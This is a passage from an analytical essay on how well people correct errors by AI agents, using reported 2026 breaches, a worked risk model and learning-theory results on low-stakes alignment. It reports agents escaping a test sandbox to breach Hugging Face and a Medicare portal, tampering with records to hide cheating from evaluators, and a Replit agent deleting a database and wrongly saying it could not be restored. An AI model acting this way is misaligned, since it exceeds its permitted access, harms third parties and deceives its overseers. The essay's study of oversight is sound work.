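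Knight's trades were as easy to reverse, physically, as those of 2010, but exchanges cancelled only a few because most prices had not moved far enough under the rules. The counterparties had traded in good faith and had a claim to their trades. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on law and other people's interests as well as technology, and a firm can't find that out by inspecting its own systems.

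Sending an email is irreversible. As Wang and colleagues put it, one can reset a test database, "but a sent message stays sent". An "undo send" button works only by holding the message back for a few seconds. Most unwanted emails do little harm, however, so counting irreversible actions is a poor way to measure danger unless one also knows what each could do. The harm from an email can also sometimes be repaired. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, no one can take the message back, but changing the password makes it useless to the stranger and avoids most of the harm.

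In July 2025, an action that looked irreversible turned out to be reversible. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. He had told it to make no changes. By his account, the agent told him it could not restore the data. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

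It is doubtful that this was a mistake in the sense used by Shah and colleagues, because the agent had been warned. The case is more useful as a test of irreversibility, because the agent was wrong about whether the damage could be undone. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might well not have attempted a repair, and the data would have stayed lost. The obvious precaution is to have someone other than the system that caused the damage judge whether it is permanent.

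### Three incidents in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 involved advanced AI agents. For two of them, the companies or governments concerned have published enough dates to compare in some detail how fast the errors progressed with how fast people responded.

The best-documented case concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents escaped and broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face traced the first action against it to 9 July and the last to 13 July, after its security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. By Hugging Face's dates, the intrusion lasted about four and a half days.

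Hugging Face began repairs quickly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected passwords and keys, and had begun a wider replacement as a precaution. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but did not yet know whose agents were involved.

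OpenAI was slower to realise what had happened. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the last action against Hugging Face. OpenAI found the link on 20 July, informed Hugging Face that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. By 23 July it had shut down the main family of models involved, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, inside OpenAI's own systems, so harm occurred even though somebody had already noticed the problem.

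There had also been earlier signals. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server, so they took the server offline and fixed the problems they had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives most weight to these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

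The second incident was much better hidden. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public medicine spending got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament. The team took up to 54 days to notice the breach and found it through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.

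OpenAI took another month to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. It emailed the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency checked that inbox once a day and saw the message on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff began checking the weakness on 14 September, and the responsible minister later asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

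Nobody seems to have stopped this breach while it was happening. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access, so the breach probably ended because the agent had finished its work. The weakness presumably stayed open to others until September.

| Incident | Time to detection | Time to stopping | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by Hugging Face | at most about 4.5 days | about 4.5 days | main repairs within about a week |
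| Hugging Face, by OpenAI | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link (from 11 July) | tests stopping after 8 days; main models shut down within 12 | rebuilding began within 9 days |
| Medicare portal | up to 54 days | apparently ended by itself | not before 87 days |

The detection lag is least certain in Anthropic's case. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and the Anadolu news agency reported that the incidents dated back to April. The first breach therefore happened three to four months before disclosure, and the detection lag is somewhere within that period. Repairs would have fallen to the three organisations, which could start only once they noticed the breaches or were told about them.

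### Whether these were mistakes, and whether correction worked

People disagree about whether these incidents belong to the subject. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that what had happened there was accidental, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its analysis, quoted by Fortune (2026), thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was finding out what it could do. On this view, the agents were pursuing a test score and got into someone else's systems by accident.

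OpenAI's technical report calls the Hugging Face incident "misaligned behavior". The agents were looking online for the answers to their tests, which OpenAI regards as cheating. In some tests, models also tried to erase or tamper with their records so that the evaluator would not notice, and they stated this aim in their written reasoning. Shah and colleagues define knowing conduct of this kind as misalignment. The Medicare agent also had evidence that it was going where it should not. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, describes it as refusing to accept "no" for an answer.

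Misalignment looks like a more likely cause of the Hugging Face incident, and probably of the Medicare one, than of Anthropic's incidents, which could be closer to mistakes if its models thought real systems were part of the exercise. The dates are useful either way, because stopping a breach takes the same steps whatever caused it. The detection lags are harder to apply to honest mistakes. They may be too long, because an agent that tampers with its own records is harder to catch than one that has made a mistake. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a scandal had led it to search billions of runs, and few organisations would search that thoroughly.

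People also disagree about how well correction worked. On the favourable reading, it succeeded, because Hugging Face expelled the intruder within days and repaired its systems, OpenAI shut the models down, and no catastrophe followed. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", since the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no patient records.

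On the less favourable reading, correction came late every time. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 54 days after the first sign of trouble in May. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

The repairs were mostly good, but harm came before correction in all three incidents. In the Medicare case, the harm was small because the portal held little sensitive information, not because of the correction. If the agent had started something that took a month on average to become serious, and correction took 54 days on average, the harm would have come first about 64% of the time (54 ÷ (54 + 30)).

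## How correction changes the mix of errors that remain

The race between harm and correction gives the chance that a single error does lasting harm. An organisation's risk depends on all of its errors together, and these differ in how common they are, how often people correct them and how much damage they can do. The following sum combines the three:

Expected catastrophes = the sum, over all types of error, of (number of errors) × (share uncorrected) × (chance that an uncorrected error is catastrophic)

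"Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same period, so 0.5 expected catastrophes a year works out to about one every two years if nothing changes. A "type" can be any group of errors, as long as the three figures are accurate for that group.

Engineers in chemical plants and on oil platforms use almost the same calculation. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes layers of protection analysis, in which a team lists every cause of one severe event, such as an explosion in an over-pressurised tank. For each cause, the team multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails, assuming the safeguards fail independently. It then adds up the results and compares the total with a limit, such as once in 10,000 years. In her example, the total is once in 833 years, which is too often. Adding an automatic vent that fails 5% of the time lowers it to once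 in about 16,700 years. The analysis covers only severe events, so better handling of trivial faults cannot improve the result.

The average correction rate uses only the first two factors in the sum, and the commonest type of error largely determines it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000,000 errors in a year, 999,000 of them ordinary and 1,000 dangerous. All the figures in this example are invented.

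| | Ordinary errors | Dangerous errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share corrected | 99.5% | 20% | 99.42% |
| Number uncorrected | 4,995 | 800 | 5,795 |
| Chance that an uncorrected error is catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 7,200 |
| Expected catastrophes | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.805 |

Dangerous errors make up 0.1% of all errors, about 14% of uncorrected errors and over 99% of expected catastrophes. The company can truthfully report that it corrects 99.42% of its errors, yet it should expect a catastrophe about every 15 months. That correction rate is also high compared with laboratory tests. In one set of simulated customer-service runs by Dokme and colleagues, models corrected the error in 260 of 1,728 runs (15%), though the researchers had picked errors that left damage behind.

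Before correction, there is 1 dangerous error for every 999 ordinary ones. People fail to correct 80% of dangerous errors but only 0.5% of ordinary ones, which is 160 times the failure rate. The errors that remain therefore include 160 dangerous ones for every 999 ordinary ones, or about 1 for every 6. An uncorrected dangerous error is also 1,000 times as likely to be catastrophic as an uncorrected ordinary one, so there are about 160 catastrophic dangerous errors for every catastrophic ordinary one.

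The selection effect is the factor of 160. If people corrected both types of error equally well, dangerous errors would still cause half of all catastrophes, because each one is much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Uneven correction raises their share to over 99%.

It also means that correction protects the company much less than the average correction rate suggests. Without correction, the company should expect about two catastrophes a year, assuming that the errors it now corrects are as dangerous as the uncorrected ones of the same type. Correction prevents only about 60% of these catastrophes, leaving 0.8 a year. That is some 70 times as many as the roughly 0.01 a year that would remain if correction prevented 99.42% of them, the same as the share of errors it corrects.

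The company could try to improve correction for either type of error, with very different results.

| Change | Average correction rate | Uncorrected errors | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.42% | 5,795 | 0.805 |
| Correct 99.9% of ordinary errors | 99.82% | 1,799 (down 69%) | 0.801 (down 0.5%) |
| Correct 60% of dangerous errors | 99.46% | 5,395 (down 7%) | 0.405 (down 50%) |

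A company that judged its safety work by the number of uncorrected errors would work on ordinary errors and gain almost nothing. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a 2026 simulation study of a US food-aid programme, found a similar limit. Even when the simulated AI reviewer caught every error it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. The number rose to 27 when staff also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in cases the AI has not flagged.

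### When the selection effect runs the other way

The factor of 160 is an assumption. If people miss one type of error 160 times as often as another, but a missed error of the first type is only 1/160 as likely to be catastrophic, then an error of either type is equally likely to cause a catastrophe. This may be true of hidden errors that change nothing important.

Beizer described an early version of the selection effect, which he called the pesticide paradox, in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). He wrote that every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that it cannot deal with. But subtle bugs need not be especially harmful. The evidence from AI reviewers is mixed. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, found that GPT-5.2 caught 45.8% of high-severity defects but only 27.0% of medium ones. It therefore missed high-severity defects about three-quarters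 as often as medium ones, a reassuring selection effect. GPT-5-mini showed a similar pattern, but two other models showed no clear difference.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which compared AI reviewers with people who had commented on instruction files for AI agents, suggests the opposite. The files' authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed but only 55% of those the AI caught, so the missed concerns seem to have mattered more. Neither study measured anything close to a catastrophe, and GPT-5.2 still missed more than half of the high-severity defects.

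### A safety measure that harmless failures could raise

Safety engineers have used an average with the same weakness. Some failures of the sensors and valves that shut down a plant in an emergency are harmless, such as false alarms. Others are dangerous because the equipment would not work when needed, and self-tests detect only some of these. The international standard IEC 61508 used the "safe failure fraction", the share of all failures that are either harmless or dangerous but detected.

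Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, pointed out that designers could raise this fraction by adding harmless failures. Suppose a device has 50 harmless failures, 30 dangerous detected ones and 20 dangerous undetected ones per billion hours, which gives a fraction of 80%. If the designer adds a non-essential feature that brings 150 more harmless failures, the fraction rises to 92%, but the device still has 20 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. Under the standard's table, passing 90% usually let the designer claim a higher safety level with the same amount of backup equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand thought this effect was probably unintended.

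A 2009 article, *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, concluded that the safe failure fraction was an unnecessary concept. According to a summary called *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the next edition of the standard stressed that failures count as safe only if they force the equipment into a safe state. It also let designers do without the fraction if they had enough backup equipment and good failure data from users. By 2015, the engineering company ABB was telling its customers that a related standard for the process industry had removed the fraction.

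A company using AI agents can raise its average correction rate in much the same way, even unintentionally. If the company in the invented example gave its agents ten times as much routine work, they would make ten times as many ordinary errors. The average correction rate would rise from 99.42% to 99.49%, but the expected number of catastrophes would also rise, from 0.805 to 0.85.

The average also leaves out how many errors there are. *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, compares two devices. One has reliable parts and 50 dangerous failures per billion hours. The other has cheap parts and 5,000, but its self-tests catch 99% of them, which also leaves 50. The two devices are equally dangerous even though the share of failures caught is very different.

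Some AI researchers now report safety separately for this reason. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and scored safety by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violation. They kept this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging "obscures critical tail risks". Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the paper, also wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute essay and expect society to contain AI accidents, but they accept that averages can hide these risks.

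However, their safety score is itself an average. It gives a high-severity violation four times the weight of a low-severity one, so an agent with one high-severity violation in 100 tasks scores the same as an agent with four low-severity ones. That may be reasonable for their simulated customer-service tasks, where a severe violation might be an incorrect refund. But a four-to-one scale cannot represent how much worse a catastrophic error is, since it can be thousands of times as harmful as a minor one.

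### The ceiling that the average sets

The average correction rate does limit the risk, because catastrophes can't outnumber uncorrected errors. In the invented example, the company can have at most 5,795 catastrophes a year. That limit is too high to be useful, since the expected number is about 7,000 times smaller. The next table gives the limit for other numbers of errors and correction rates.

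| Errors in a year | 99% corrected | 99.99% corrected | 99.9999% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The ceiling is useful for a small operation with a very high correction rate. If a clinic's AI system makes 100 errors a year and 99.99% of them are corrected in time, the clinic should expect a catastrophe at most once a century. The clinic could not establish such a rate from 100 errors of its own, but it might get the figure from a supplier with many similar customers. Each clinic could reasonably feel safe at that rate, but the supplier could not, because with a million such clinics the ceiling is 10,000 catastrophes a year.

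Knowing how common dangerous errors are gives a much tighter limit. In the invented example, the average of 99.42% leaves 5,795 errors uncorrected but doesn't show how many of them are dangerous. If none are, the company should expect about 0.006 catastrophes a year. If all 1,000 dangerous errors are among them, it should expect about 1. The same average is therefore consistent with risks that differ by a factor of about 170.

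This range narrows only when the uncorrected share of all errors falls below the dangerous share, which here requires an average correction rate above 99.9%. At 99.99%, only 100 errors remain uncorrected, so even if all of them are dangerous, the company should expect at most 0.1 catastrophes a year. An average correction rate can therefore be strong evidence of safety, but the rarer the dangerous errors are, the higher it has to be to give any information about them.

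Limiting what an error can do lowers the risk at any correction rate. If an agent has no access to anything that would let it cause a catastrophe, the last factor in the sum is zero. The Medicare breach did little harm for a similar reason.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object that it shows nothing about the real world. Every catastrophe is by definition an uncorrected error, just as every house that burned down had a fire that nobody put out in time. That is true whether a town loses one house a century or a street every week, so it doesn't help us work out how common catastrophes are.

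I think this objection succeeds against anyone who treats premise 2 as evidence of danger. Premise 2 doesn't establish a selection effect either. If people corrected every type of error equally well, every catastrophe would still be an uncorrected error, but the uncorrected errors would have the same mix of types as all errors. The selection effect comes from premise 3, which is a factual claim about which errors people fail to correct. The example's 0.8 expected catastrophes come from three invented inputs: 1,000 dangerous errors, 80% of them uncorrected, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that each uncorrected one is catastrophic.

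The objection does not make the average correction rate better evidence of safety, though. Someone who argues from a rate of 99.42% that catastrophe is unlikely has to estimate the same three numbers, and the sum is useful because it identifies them.

The results change a great deal with those numbers, as the table shows.

| Case | Average correction rate | Expected catastrophes a year | Roughly one every |
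|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99.42% | 0.805 | 15 months |
| Dangerous errors 1,000 times rarer | 99.50% | 0.006 | 170 years |
| Uncorrected share of both types halved | 99.71% | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| Uncorrected share of both types cut to a tenth | 99.94% | 0.08 | 12 years |

If dangerous errors are 1,000 times rarer, the company has one a year instead of 1,000. The expected number of catastrophes falls by a factor of about 140, while the average correction rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary errors now account for most expected catastrophes, but the single dangerous error still accounts for about 14%, so premise 4 remains true and the average correction rate remains weak evidence. Someone can therefore accept the whole numbered argument and expect a catastrophe only once in 170 years. The disagreement is mostly about how common dangerous errors are, which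 is hard to estimate when people may never have seen one.

Reviewers can also check less when errors are rarer. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more of a draft when the researchers told it that errors were more common. It usually checked either everything or nothing, switching near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. The experiment tested one model and no people, but anyone who pays for review has the same incentive. Suppose ordinary errors in the example become ten times rarer, and reviewers respond by correcting only half of them. Ordinary errors would then cause about 0.05 expected catastrophes a year instead of 0.005, even though the agents had improved.

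### Improving correction for every type at once

The average correction rate is most useful when an improvement reduces the uncorrected share of every type of error by the same proportion. If better monitoring halves that share for both ordinary and dangerous errors, the expected number of catastrophes also halves. The average then accurately reflects changes in the risk, although it does not give the level of risk.

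Some evidence suggests that improvements can work this way. *CR-Bench-v2* tested Reflexion, a technique in which a model criticises its own work and tries again. Reflexion raised detection for every model in every group of defects large enough to judge, but the gains were uneven. GPT-5.2's largest gain was on compatibility defects, where detection rose from 12.8% to 43.6% and the share missed fell by about a third.

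Some errors remain despite any such improvement, including those that Dokme and colleagues proved impossible to repair. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly shows, in a mathematical model of AI agents in finance, that when harm is irreversible, reviewing actions and being able to undo them cannot replace preventing the harm by removing the agent's opportunity to do it.

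In the invented example, preventing half of the dangerous errors would reduce expected catastrophes to about 0.4 a year, as would raising the correction rate for those errors from 20% to 60%. Preventing half of them would still halve the catastrophes they cause even if nobody could correct any of the rest.

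## What learning theory proves about errors that cannot be undone

Besides repairing the damage from an error, people can use the error to retrain the system so that it makes fewer such errors later. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms improve with data, includes proofs that this works, but almost all of them assume that the learner can recover from its errors. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this assumption lets an algorithm "cheerfully try all possible behaviors", since it can always make up for a bad start. A surgical robot can't safely learn this way because some of its errors would be permanent.

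### Regret

In online learning, a learner makes a series of decisions and gets feedback as it goes. For example, a spam filter might guess whether each of 10,000 emails is spam, take a loss of 1 for each wrong guess, and adjust itself before the next email. Nobody expects the learner to be perfect, so theorists compare it with a reference, such as the best fixed set of filtering rules. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the reference's. If the filter misfiles 300 emails and the best fixed rules would have misfiled 200, its regret is 100, or 0.01 per email.

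A regret bound is a proven limit on this number. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) gives many such bounds, and the typical one is proportional to √T, where T is the number of decisions. Ignoring the constant, regret is then at most 100 points after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million. The limit on total regret keeps growing, but the limit per decision falls from 0.01 points to 0.001 and approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the learner ends up doing about as well as the reference on average.

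These bounds need a limit on the loss from any one decision, which for the spam filter is one point. Without a limit, the first loss could be so large compared with the later ones that the learner never recovers, according to the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019). The spam filter's guess about one email also has no effect on which email comes next. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes this as one way standard models rule out catastrophe from the start.

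### Christiano's low-stakes condition

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied these ideas to AI systems in his 2021 essay *Low-Stakes Alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so people need to care only about average behaviour over a long time. His argument compares an AI system with an aligned one, which acts as people intend.

The system receives T inputs in turn and produces an output for each. ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the largest difference that the choice of a single output could make if the system behaved as intended afterwards. Because ρ includes all the later consequences, an irreversible action can still be low-stakes, as sending an unwanted email usually is.

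The delay, *k*, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results of the first. The system can repeat an error throughout the delay, so it can do up to ρ*k* damage before anyone corrects it. Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to at most a constant times ρ*k*√T.

Changing one decision at a time links the total loss to regret. The argument starts with an imagined history in which the system makes every decision as intended. It replaces the first decision with the one the system actually made, then the second, and so on until every decision is the actual one. Each replacement adds a loss of at most ρ, and the total loss is the sum of these losses. This is the same sum as in online learning, with ρ as the limit on each loss, so the √T bound applies.

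The table shows the result for 10,000 decisions and a delay of 10, ignoring the constant, so *k*√T is 10 × 100 = 1,000. The last column is ρ × T, the most the system could lose if it never learned anything.

| Largest loss from one decision (ρ), as a share of everything at stake | Christiano's bound | Limit without any learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 times everything |
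| 1% | 10 times everything | 100 times everything |

In the top row, the guarantee is useful because retraining lowers the possible loss from 10% to 1%. In the bottom row, it is useless because the bound is more than the total at stake. Orabona gives a tighter bound for delayed feedback, which grows with √(*k*T) instead of *k*√T, but in the bottom row it is still about three times the total at stake.

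Running the system for longer helps if the value at stake grows with the number of decisions while ρ stays fixed, because √T grows more slowly than T. It doesn't help if a single decision could destroy everything, because ρ is then 100% however long the system runs, and the bound gets worse with every decision.

The errors in premise 3 make this bound weak. An irreversible error with large effects raises ρ. A hidden error raises *k*, because developers can't retrain the system on an error they haven't noticed. A fast error can do all its harm within the delay, before developers correct it.

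Even in low-stakes situations, the guarantee is proved only for convex losses, whose graphs are shaped like a bowl, so that small downhill adjustments always lead towards the lowest point. Neural networks, which underlie current AI systems, have losses with many separate dips. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, partly because any difficulty in training would also hold back the aligned system he uses for comparison. The experiments he knew of in 2021 broadly fitted this view, but he presents it as a heuristic argument.

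He also first assumes that developers can measure exactly how good each decision was. They usually can't, since the consequences may take years to appear, so he settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one by the best available estimates. The condition also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because retraining has to keep working.

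Many small decisions can add up to a catastrophe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of tiny steps. Each step is low-stakes, but if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, they can't train them to avoid the bad steps, and things can gradually deteriorate.

### Why an agent cannot try everything

When a single decision can do great harm, there are problems that no algorithm can solve without help. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must choose between two actions without any information about which one leads to high reward forever and which leads to low reward forever.

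Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin ends up in Hell half the time, so over 10,000 steps it loses about 5,000 in reward on average. An agent that favours one action does worse if that action leads to Hell. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, so the average loss per step never shrinks. The agent can't try both actions because its first choice is final, so it finds out whether it chose wrongly only when it can no longer use the information.

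Where danger keeps returning, an agent that explores thoroughly can have a less than even chance of avoiding disaster. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents whose performance is guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep testing everything, because an option it has neglected might turn out to be the best. They proved that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could no longer destroy itself, which they call "incapacitated".

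The proof assumes that the agent can never secure permanent near-perfect reward. It also concerns agents that run forever and treat every computable environment as possible, so it doesn't predict that a particular coding agent will ruin itself. Cohen and colleagues mainly criticise the common assumption in their field that an agent can get from any state to any other. In such a world, "every mistake can be recovered from".

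Their definition of optimal performance can also conceal ruin, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. Once an agent is in Hell, every policy does equally badly, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Plaut and colleagues reject this scoring and run the agent and a reference separately from the same starting point, so an agent in Hell loses points for every step that the reference spends in Heaven.

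### What a mentor adds

Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against a mentor, whom it can ask for help at any step. The mentor shows the agent what they would do in its current situation, so the agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it. The researchers want both the agent's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help to shrink towards zero.

Asking alone is not enough, because in an unlimited world no situation recurs exactly and the agent would have to ask forever. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, instead of doing what the mentor would do in the current one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L × *d*, where *d* is the distance between the two situations and L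 is a constant. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

The agent first works out what it would do by itself. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its guesses.

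The standard for "close enough" has to become stricter as the run gets longer, because the agent must survive every step. An extra 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per step leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). A low average risk per step is therefore not enough. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, to shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

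Their theorem shows that one algorithm meets all these goals, given some standard assumptions about how learnable the mentor's behaviour is. Let *n* be the number of dimensions, meaning the separate quantities needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, total regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than T^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). Dividing by T shows that average regret and the share of steps with a question shrink at least as fast as 1 ÷ T^(1/(2*n* + 2)). So does the total extra risk of catastrophe.

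| Dimensions (*n*) | Share of steps with a question after 1 million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

These figures set every constant in the formula to 1, so they show the trend and are not predictions. They rise because the agent needs an earlier example near every situation it might meet. If examples must be about a tenth of a unit apart, covering a line takes 10, a square takes 100, and *n* dimensions take 10^*n*. A patient's medical history takes far more than ten numbers to describe. With that many dimensions, the theorem still holds, but the agent would ask its mentor about nearly everything for longer than anyone could wait.

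Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks its mentor. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which means always knowing when a situation is too unfamiliar to handle alone, and they call this a major open problem. If the mentor would make a fatal error, the agent may make it too and incur no regret.

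### When there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains, which always earns 0, or acts, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting is good in familiar situations, and its result can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

They first proved that caution is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from familiar ones is infinite, an algorithm that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. But caution can also fail. Suppose an agent receives T inputs, each at distance T from anything familiar. In one possible world, every action earns 1, so an agent that never acts misses out on T. In another, acting even once loses about L × T. The agent can't tell these worlds apart without acting, so no algorithm can guarantee that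 its average loss shrinks as T grows.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations and stops where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret shrinks towards zero if the inputs come independently from one fixed source, though that regret again rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. The algorithm also works only if doing nothing is safe, which is true for an agent drafting emails but not for one balancing a power grid.

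### A safety case that relies on low stakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use Christiano's condition. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper, after which staff reset the datacentre. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and the one that persuades a real or simulated human judge gets the reward.

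The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well makes errors in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on low stakes. Buhl and colleagues assume that serious harm would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent can't make that many errors before the reset. For example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least Z errors is about 1 in 9 million if Z is 10 and about 63% if Z is 1, even though the average error rate is the same.

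Buhl and colleagues are mainly worried about deliberate sabotage, so they cautiously treat the errors as if a skilled opponent had chosen them. Honest mistakes would be less likely to combine in the worst way. Either kind of error does more damage when ε or ρ is larger, and they bound the total loss by O(ρ*k*√T + ρε′T). The first term is Christiano's bound, and the second, which grows in proportion to T, comes from errors that remain even after successful training.

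If ρ is 0.001% of everything at stake, *k* is 10 and ε′ is 1%, then after 10,000 decisions the first part is 1% and the second is only 0.1%. After a million decisions, both are 10%, and beyond that the second part is larger. Retraining removes the errors that feedback reveals, so over a long run a growing share of the loss comes from errors that feedback doesn't reveal.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument fails in high-stakes settings. Claim 4 is false by definition there, and claim 3 fails because the developer can't wait for errors and retrain. They hope to extend the argument in two ways. Developers might check candidate actions and train on them before the agent takes any. Human judges might also make fewer errors on more serious matters, so that the remaining errors are unimportant, which would be a reassuring selection effect like the one GPT-5.2 showed in code review. Buhl and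 colleagues are "far from confident" in these ideas. They also think that nobody can yet make a strong version of the low-stakes argument, partly because developers can't show that an agent isn't holding back during training.

### Where average performance is enough

Good average performance is enough when ρ*k*√T is small compared with everything at stake, feedback identifies the errors, and retraining keeps working. A coding agent may come close to meeting these conditions if it works on a copy of a project, tests run after each change, and a person decides what to merge. If the same agent gets access to the only copy of a company's data, ρ rises sharply, but the record of corrected errors stays the same. The average correction rate includes neither ρ nor *k*, so it can't show whether the conditions hold.

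Outside them, a good average can't make up for a catastrophe. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), Christiano therefore measures two things separately: the chance of a catastrophe and the total reward if none happens. To lower the first, he suggests having an adversary invent situations in which the agent might fail, a judge mark the catastrophic ones, and the agent train on them before it is deployed. This assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. In a comment, the AI researcher Rohin Shah called that assumption somewhat strong. Christiano doubts that this kind of training can work alone.

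However, a system with an empty guarantee may still lose nothing, even if the bound on its losses is ten times everything at stake, because the bound limits the worst case without describing the typical one. A high-stakes system may turn out fine, but these theorems give no reason to expect this unless the system also has something like a reliable mentor or a safe way to do nothing.

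## What accident records in other industries show

Proofs about learning describe the worst case, and AI agents have too short a history to show how often it happens. Hospitals, nuclear plants, refineries and mines have kept records for much longer. Those records help show whether people correct some kinds of error much less often than others, as premise 3 claims, and whether a good record with small failures is a reason to expect few large ones.

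### Drug errors at four stages

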